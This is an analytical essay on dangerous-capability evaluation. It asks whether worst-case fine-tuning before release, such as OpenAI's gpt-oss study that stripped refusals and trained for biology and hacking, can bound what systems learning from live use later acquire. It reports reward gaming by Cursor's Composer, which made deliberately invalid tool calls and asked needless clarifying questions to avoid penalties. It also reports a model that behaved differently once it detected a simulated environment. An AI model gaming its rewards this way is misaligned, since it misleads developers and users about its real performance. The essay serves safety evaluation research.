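Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from over 99% to 50%.

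Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model scored about 9 points higher than the trained one when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more likely but didn't create new ones.

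Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this result. A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 of these and had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. Guessing is also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

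Supporters of reinforcement learning replied that the training had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, summarizes the reply as saying that models can discover new solutions if they get unfamiliar tasks and enough time. The survey also describes a proof that methods of this kind make no progress if the model never produces a correct answer. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result.

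*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) narrowed the disagreement by finding that the outcome depended on the training that came before reinforcement learning. After supervised training on the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more reliable. When it started directly from a partly trained model, the share of questions solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) also rose. This difference in prior training can't fully explain the dispute, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had also skipped supervised training, and 32 attempts may be too few for the original model to catch up.

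*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems rather than only the total number solved. During training, the model began solving some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts and stopped solving others it had solved before, so the total can fall despite real gains. After training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model's pass@256 exceeded the original model's on difficult tests. Even so, failing 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

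Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at what the training changes within an answer. They used a small Qwen3 model and 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tested the original model, the trained model, and a combination that used the original model's output except where the two models ranked different next words or word fragments highest. In those cases, about 4% of the total, the combination used the trained model's choice.

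| Attempts per problem | Original model | After reinforcement learning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

With one attempt, the combination did nearly as well as the trained model. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain in the main experiment. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to make the model check its work, lowered the score. Most of the gain depended on making the right choice at the right moment, which would be hard to reproduce with a prompt.

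The combination's lead at 256 attempts suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own score shows. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created new solutions, because no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model could produce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives the sceptics some further support. It found that the training changed which answers a model gives but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

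The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do occasionally, but under some conditions it also enables the model to solve problems it couldn't in practice solve before.

### What evaluators can do with many attempts

If reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, evaluators can estimate its effects without training the model. They can give the released model 256 attempts at each dangerous task and treat the share it solves at least once (pass@256) as a ceiling on the share it will solve in one attempt after reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, that ceiling would have been 61.6%, far above the trained model's 19.8%. Yue and colleagues similarly use the original model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the best that training could achieve, and six training algorithms all fell more than 40 points short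 of it.

This shortcut needs a reliable grader, and evaluators can learn little from it about an attacker who can also make hundreds of attempts after the model has learned. Evaluators who do fine-tune should test the original model too, and count a task as solved if either version solves it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a model's average score can rise even when it can no longer solve some problems that the original model could solve with repeated attempts. A worst-case score based only on the fine-tuned model could miss some of those problems.

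The shortcut fails when people or other models supply good solutions during use. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 performed well above its original version, however many attempts each was given. Experts who correct a deployed system's work could provide similar material, as could users who paste in another model's answers. If the developer trains the system on that material, the system can gain abilities that no number of attempts at release would have revealed.

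### Measuring what a deployed system has learned

EDL could in principle help a developer notice this. Calculating it requires only the loss on each example before the update and the loss on a separate test set afterward. A developer that updates a model's weights from use could record both, and a rise in the bits absorbed per example would be a warning that the model is learning something new. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives some theoretical support for reading total EDL this way by proving that a closely related quantity is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights.

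In practice, the log would miss a lot because Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, and they say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work. For example, a coding tool that learns from whether users accept its changes has rewards but no correct answers to measure against. EDL also depends on the training method. If a developer lowers the learning rate, so that each example changes the weights less, EDL can change even though the examples are the same.

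The test examples have to resemble the training examples, but what people ask of a product changes over time. If users start making easier requests, the final loss will fall even if the model has learned nothing, and the drop in the log will look like learning.

Rare subjects are a more serious problem for safety. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves hacking, and the system learns enough to lower its loss by 2 bits on each of those requests. Its average loss falls by 0.0002 bits, which nobody would notice among ordinary fluctuations. The developer could keep a separate log and test set for hacking, but the smaller sample would make the estimate less certain, and neither would show hacking skill that came from ordinary programming work.

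A low total doesn't mean a system is safe, either. In the invented example, 2.1 bits were enough to raise the probability of a correct answer from 25% to 87%. Worst-case fine-tuning is better for finding abilities that so little training can bring out, and a log is better for detecting a long period of teaching after release. Neither the log nor the formula predicts how far that teaching will go, and Donoway and colleagues list how to predict ceilings as an open question. A system that learns only by storing notes would have no weight updates to log.

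Developers could avoid several of these problems by directly measuring how much more a deployed system would have to learn to gain a dangerous skill. Every month, they would fine-tune a fresh copy of the system on the same hacking examples with the same settings. If a copy made at release had to learn 900 bits from the examples but one made six months later had to learn only 50, the system would have learned much of the groundwork through use, even if its ordinary hacking score had not changed.

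## OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI couldn't recall downloaded copies, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by fine-tuning it for biology and for hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt, which is still the most explicit published use of fine-tuning to estimate a worst case.

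### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect examples of dangerous work, and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch; an attacker who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

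OpenAI then acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss with the reinforcement-learning methods it uses for its own reasoning models. It expected better scores in specific dangerous areas but no dramatic rise in general ability, because gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. But other researchers have reached record results by training the model on single hard problems, so it still had plenty to learn. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold for it and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

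OpenAI first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its score on a general science test stayed about the same. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

### Biology

OpenAI trained the biology version to use a web browser while answering a mixture of public and private question sets. It also took laboratory procedures from the internet, had its o3 model insert errors, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss fell furthest short of human experts at this task.

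The yardstick was o3 itself, a model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The internal tests compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with both o3 and human experts:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above experts, below o3 |
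| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that usually take practical experience or contacts in the field | 80% | Below experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in procedures that are not available online | 36.4% | Below experts and o3 |

The one-point lead over o3 means little, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first on that test as well.

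Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, for example, because it refused to answer. The training therefore taught the model less biology than the rise in its scores suggests. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model on each question didn't help.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four automated tests of its own, and the results were less reassuring than OpenAI's internal ones. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. But SecureBio also tested the model on design tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's overall assessment put the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

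### Cybersecurity

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. It trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges of high-school, college or unclassified difficulty and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model could use a terminal with standard hacking tools and browse the web, except for sites that might contain solutions.

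After the training, the model's score on professional challenges was slightly higher, but by less than the margin of error, and it was still three points below o3's. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, so these scores already account for repeated tries.

OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it on the next. Without hints, every model scored zero. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and a model with a 5% chance of breaking into a particular network would fail all 30 about one time in five. So the zeros don't rule out occasional success on any single network, but a model with a 5% chance on all five would be very unlikely to score zero on every one.

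Wallace and colleagues say the gain was small because web browsing and the removal of refusals, which had helped in biology, didn't help here. The original model never refused these tasks, and the trained version didn't open the browser in 74% of its attempts. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking.

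OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3 and let the model propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four points.

Finally, they estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once, using this curve:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is below 1 if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If p were 5%, for example, the model would need 27 attempts to reach 75% if the attempts were independent (α = 1), but about 730 if α were 0.5. For the real scores, the curve gave an estimate of 367 attempts. That many failures would probably give away an attacker on a live network, but someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could fail that often without being noticed.

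The estimate also assumes that the model learns nothing between attempts. A system that kept notes on what failed, or trained on its few successes, might need far fewer attempts.

### One bound and one comparison

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded from these results that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model already scored about as well.

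Only the conclusion about High capability sets an upper bound on what gpt-oss could do after further training. It would be wrong if someone trained the model past the High threshold. The comparison with other open models could be true even of a very dangerous model. If ten models that could help a novice make a biological weapon were already available for download, an eleventh would add little, but it would still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together make open models dangerous.

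The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* now focuses more on the comparison. The original abstract said that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference instead concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

The comparison doesn't bound what a system that learns in use could become, and its result depends on which other models are available at the time.

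### Which limits matter for a learning system

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their scores might be too low. The most serious for a learning system is that the training data was fairly small and had gaps. The hacking challenges covered cryptography well but included no real zero-days (flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about). A system that helped security teams every day could come across many of them. Of the four premises behind a usable ceiling, OpenAI's methods support EFFORT strongly but DATA much less strongly.

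Wallace and colleagues also used basic tools. They didn't use software that helps an agent track its progress and hand parts of a task to other agents, though other researchers had already improved results with it. OpenAI says in the model card that the model's hacking scores are probably lower bounds on what it can do. Systems that learn through notes rely on this kind of software, so the study provides little evidence about them.

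The model's failures suggest another way it could improve. An agent could learn from ordinary programming work to run slow commands in the background and to give a promising approach another try. If the lack of such habits was holding gpt-oss back, a system that learned them from its customers could become better at hacking without ever seeing an example of it. A developer that watched only for hacking data would miss this.

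OpenAI also didn't repeat the model's initial training with the dangerous documents put back in. It had filtered out hazardous material on biological weapons and roughly halved some other biology data. To see whether the halving mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well on biology, so adding ordinary biology texts might not help an attacker much. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if users supplied the hazardous documents.

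OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and compared it with rival open models as released. This does not affect the bound, but it made the rivals look weaker than they would be if an attacker fine-tuned them. The comparison is therefore more cautious, since gpt-oss probably added less than the scores imply.

### What outside reviewers said

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The laboratory procedures with deliberate errors were partly a response to this advice.

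METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and published its own account in October, under a nondisclosure agreement and with text that OpenAI had to approve. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of its seven suggestions for improving the model's performance, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

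METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, the only one of the four biology tests it considered on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The test therefore seemed likely to determine whether a model counted as High. If so, much of the bound in biology depended on whether gpt-oss could learn to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Another reviewer recommended dropping the test because it imperfectly represents real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.

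METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the safety margin, or how long it would last for a model that kept improving. The margin in biology may have been small, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High only weeks earlier.

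The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, along with companies that might make the model more dangerous by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Similarly, people could improve a learning system's dangerous skills while only trying to do their jobs.

### Later worst-case tests

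Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues later measured how much more dangerous open models become when their safeguards are removed. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capability more in larger models, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard test on a small model will predict the worst case for a large one.

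*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, tested whether a model could resist worst-case fine-tuning if it had never seen the dangerous material. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers and similar documents about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments).

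The filtered models learned some of the material but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier defenses, which developers add after a model's main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen fine-tuning steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore any of the missing knowledge, which is encouraging for a system whose users never mention the subject.

The same models did well, however, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Circuit breaking, the technique behind the harder password locks, could prevent this, but no defense in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. Evaluators who only fine-tuned a filtered model would therefore have underestimated what it could do as part of a system that can look things up in its own notes.

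O'Brien and colleagues also ask whether their attack was large enough. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more, so they expect good data to be harder to get than extra training steps. The creators of their test material reported spending more than $200,000 on the documents and questions. The experiments covered only small, text-only models and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology.

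At first, the researchers were more optimistic. In the University of Oxford's 2025 announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". By fall 2026, the study's lead author, O'Brien (2026), worried that it had painted "a too rosy picture", since attackers can fine-tune a model on the filtered-out data or simply show it the data. O'Brien had played down fine-tuning in 2025 because a chatbot then offered little to someone who could already find the material. Agents that carry out whole experiments have changed that, and O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models.

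Developers have begun to use it anyway. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training texts and the reinforcement-learning tasks. The model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Maier pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that nobody outside the company could check such figures until it released the weights.

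The 90.5% score is the better starting point for a worst-case estimate, because an attacker could put the missing material back. Worst-case fine-tuning might raise the score further.

### Since o3 was the yardstick

Staying below o3 was reassuring in August 2025, when OpenAI could say that existing models were well short of High in cybersecurity. Open models have since moved far beyond that point. Import AI (2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had compared open and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tests. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model.

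The change is clearer in longer attacks. The US standards agency NIST published joint American and British tests of Kimi K3, the open-weight predecessor of K3.1 Pro. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. OpenAI used five different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but in 2025 even o3 could not complete any of those five without hints.

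TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

Stronger open models make it even easier to argue that gpt-oss adds little to what attackers already have. But they don't confirm that gpt-oss itself will stay below the threshold, and evaluators can't reuse the argument for a new model that is more capable than existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues had already written that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and developers would need new ways to stop people from training them for dangerous tasks.

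## Whether real use supplies training data that evaluators lack

OpenAI trained gpt-oss hard, but the training examples had gaps that data from a widely used product might fill. The premise DATA is that a model learns at least as much from an evaluator's examples as from those it is given after release. Judging this premise requires knowing what training data companies get from their users' activity. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has published one of the most detailed accounts of this.

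### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor has its own model, Composer, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company trains it on the reactions of the people who use it. Cursor published their account on March 26, 2026. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Programmers work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
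2. Software turns the programmers' reactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts all of Composer's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

A cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because a reward is most useful for training the model version that earned it, and training on an older version's data can reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy even with fresh data, and they need large batches to see progress.

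Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the new training, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures measure how satisfied users were and how fast the model worked. They don't show whether the hardest task Composer could complete had changed, so they are weak evidence for or against a ceiling on its ability.

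The tests in step 4 check for significant regressions, where the new version is worse than the old one. A version that had become much better at breaking into networks would pass, as long as it had not become significantly worse at ordinary programming.

Cursor says it trains on live users because people are harder to simulate than computers. The company can build a convincing copy of a programmer's machine, but a model that plays the programmer will get some reactions wrong. If Cursor is right, a laboratory mainly lacks people's reactions and can reproduce much of the rest.

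Cursor first used live training on Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Cursor reported that one resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had apparently learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. This improves the product, but it isn't evidence that the new version could write code its predecessor couldn't.

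### Rewards that Composer learned to exploit

Live rewards can also reinforce unwanted behavior. Composer uses tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. With a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average, so an invalid call scores higher. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

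In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

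Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain, whereas a simulation records a higher score. This is reasonable for tricks that annoy people, though Cursor's own monitoring caught the excessive questions.

Both cases support the view that an evaluator's clean examples are more useful than raw reactions. They also show why re-testing a learning system is difficult: a model that has learned to avoid difficult tasks could score low even if it is able to do them. Evaluators would have to fine-tune it again before trusting the result.

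### Training in copies of real sessions

Most of what Cursor has published about gains in ability concerns training in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine with the tools that customers have, and a duplicate of Cursor's servers handled the tools that needed a server.

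On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. During reinforcement learning, the average score and the best score from several attempts both rose, which suggests that the training did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve. Cursor attributes the next version, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

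A 25-point gain on a test of ability and a 2% rise in edits kept measure different things, so we can't compare them to determine which kind of training teaches a model more. But the 25-point gain does show that a developer can make a model much more capable without waiting for the public to use it.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn a better reward in the fake one. An evaluator who trains a model in a simulated network could have the same problem, and end up measuring how well the model does in the simulation rather than how well it would do in a real network.

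### Research systems that learn from live use

Two research projects offer a way to add this kind of learning to almost any agent. Both run the model on a server that other software can query, and the server trains the model on the conversations that pass through it.

*CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trains a deployed model on real situations, each of which happens only once. Popular forms of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same problem, but a deployed agent can't ask a customer to start over. CLaaS therefore stores each attempt and reuses it in many training steps. It updates a small add-on to the model and loads the new version while the service keeps running.

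They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 100 scenarios. Another model played a user who tried, over several messages, to make the agent break its operator's rules, and who adapted as the agent improved. The agent kept to the rules 27.2% of the time without learning, 24.1% with earlier examples in its prompt, and 75.2% with the best training method. With one of the other methods, results improved as old attempts were reused for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

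Fallah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model once can't prepare it for an opponent who keeps adapting. That may be true, but their comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned once on the same attacks. They also used a model as the attacker instead of live users, which an evaluator could do before release.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of what people write. After each response, a judge model reads the user's next message or the output of a tool and rates the response as good, bad or neither. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system then works out how the model would have answered with the hint in its prompt, and trains the model to answer that way without the hint.

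In the main test, a larger model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who all used the same agent. The agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn these users' preferences when it trained on both the good-or-bad scores and the hints. It needed 14.1 with only the scores and 29.7 with only the hints, since many messages contain no correction. But the preferences were all about style: the student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, the teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The result shows that a model can adapt to people quickly, but an evaluator who cares about dangerous skills loses little by not knowing preferences like these.

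### Private code and documents

Companies hold large amounts of code, records and working knowledge that never reach the public internet. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on such material at Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people used the product every day.

After the model suggested code, the software waited until the programmer had finished with that part of the file, then recorded the code there. Another model cut this down to the piece the programmer had needed at that moment, and further checks removed errors, passwords and malicious code. The final version served as the correct answer for training. The programmer's correction therefore works as a demonstration, which contains far more information than a click on "accept".

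Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The initial model had already been fine-tuned on conventional data, so the corrections apparently added something that this data lacked. Some of the gain may have come from better timing, as with Tab, because Dong and colleagues also trained the model on when to suggest nothing. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model was not just making fewer suggestions.

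Those figures cover Tencent Cloud's own staff. Among outside users, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, even though their projects were different. If the model had mainly memorized Tencent's business logic, the gain should have been much smaller outside the company. Most of what the model learned therefore seems to be general, and an evaluator could probably teach a model the same things with private code from another source.

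Developers can already use their own employees' work as a substitute for data from use after release. Cursor draws the tasks for CursorBench from its engineers' sessions. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and comes with a much shorter description. A security company could similarly give an evaluator records of its past investigations.

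Evaluators have no substitute for facts about one organization, such as the layout of a bank's network. A model that learned them would be more dangerous to that bank, but its score on a general hacking test would barely change. A new attack technique in the bank's records is more likely to push the model above the ceiling, because the model could use it against other targets.

### Results of physical experiments

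In biology, a model often needs laboratory results to learn whether an idea works. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed six rounds of experiments, using the results of each round to design the next.

The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and made one protein at 40% lower cost than the best earlier method. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the accompanying paper, also reports a 27% higher yield. People still had to improve procedures and handle materials, and OpenAI has not yet shown similar gains with other proteins.

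The laboratory's feedback can't be credited with the whole gain, because GPT-5 also received a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. According to OpenAI, immediately after getting the computer and browser, it proposed many mixtures that beat the previous best. An evaluator can provide those tools without a laboratory. Reaching the record then took three rounds and two months, about twice the minimum time the EU code sets for most evaluations.

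Results from old experiments can be used in place of new experiments. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer et al., 2026) collects 1,389 completed genetic screens, which are experiments that switch genes off or alter their activity to see which ones affect a cell. A model picks genes to test, and software reveals the original results for those genes. The score is the number of relevant genes the model finds, divided by the number that random choice would find.

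Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.38 without seeing any results and 4.71 when it saw them after each round. About nine-tenths of its advantage over random choice came from what it knew beforehand. Edwards and colleagues found that current models do use experimental feedback, though only modestly. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) had concluded from tests with shuffled results that language models did not use it at all.

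A much smaller specialized model did better with feedback because it had trained on 1,349 of the older screens. It scored 4.83 alone and 5.67 when Gemini chose the first three rounds. Its performance kept rising with the number of past experiments, with no clear plateau. This helps evaluators because it shows that archives can be used to train a model to learn from results. But a drug company with a larger private archive could improve the model more than an evaluator who has only the published one.

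Feedback may help even less when experiments are scarce. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins. They replayed 36 sets of old measurements, starting with 96 results and adding 96 in each of six rounds. Repeated advice based on the new results did not do detectably better than a single recommendation in the first round, but the study was too imprecise to show that the two were equally good. It also kept Claude's weights fixed.

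An evaluator may find no archived results from the most dangerous experiments to use for fine-tuning. Few customers would produce such results either, but data from one specialized laboratory might be enough to push the model past the evaluator's estimate of the most it could learn after release.

### Other people's reactions

There is good evidence that live reactions improve a product, but the effects are fairly small. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day test in two Chinese provinces of a system that ranked potential customers for sales staff and learned from the outcomes. Sales rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in the other, although the smaller increase was barely statistically significant. *AIGQ* (2026) found that in a ten-day test on the shopping site Taobao, daily training on users' clicks made people more likely to click on suggested searches.

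An evaluator can simulate users, as both research projects did, or pay people to take part. People's reactions matter most for abilities that involve influencing people, such as writing a fraudulent email that gets someone to reveal a password. A model trained against a simulated victim may learn tricks that fool the simulation but not real people, so evaluators would need to test those tricks on volunteers. Reactions matter much less for finding flaws in software, because evaluators can run an attack on the software to see whether it works.

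### Events after the test

An evaluator can't train a model on a software flaw that nobody has discovered yet, or on a research paper that hasn't been published. Past data can give some idea of how much such new information would help. Edwards and colleagues trained their model on older screens and tested it on later ones. Evaluators could similarly fine-tune a model on security research up to a certain date, then add the next six months of research and measure how much its hacking score rises. The model's original training data must also stop at that date, or the model will already have learned from the later research.

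The size of that rise would help in choosing a safety margin, but one major discovery could exceed the margin. A frozen model with a web browser has this problem too, since it can read about a new flaw on the day someone publishes it.

### Answer keys against noisy reactions

Supporters of the ceiling can reply that evaluators don't need the same data as users if the model learns more from each of the evaluators' examples. Evaluators have answer keys and expert demonstrations, whereas a user may accept bad code without noticing its flaws or reject good code in a hurry.

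A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a user's reaction matches the truth with probability q. The information in one reaction, in bits, is:

I = 1 + q × log₂(q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

| Chance that the reaction is right | Information per reaction | Reactions needed to match one reliable grade |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2 |
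| 80% | 0.28 bits | 4 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 34 |

A popular product might collect 34 reactions more cheaply than an evaluator can obtain one expert grade, so volume matters. But the figures in the table are based on the assumption that users' mistakes are random. If most users approve of code that looks tidy but has a hidden flaw, more reactions will only train the model to write more such code.

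Edwards and colleagues provide some evidence that demonstrations improve a model more than reinforcement learning does. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on records of a stronger model choosing genes, which raised its score by 0.91, from 2.65 to 3.56. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes then added only 0.13. The order favors demonstrations, since gains may have been easier at the start, but the difference is large.

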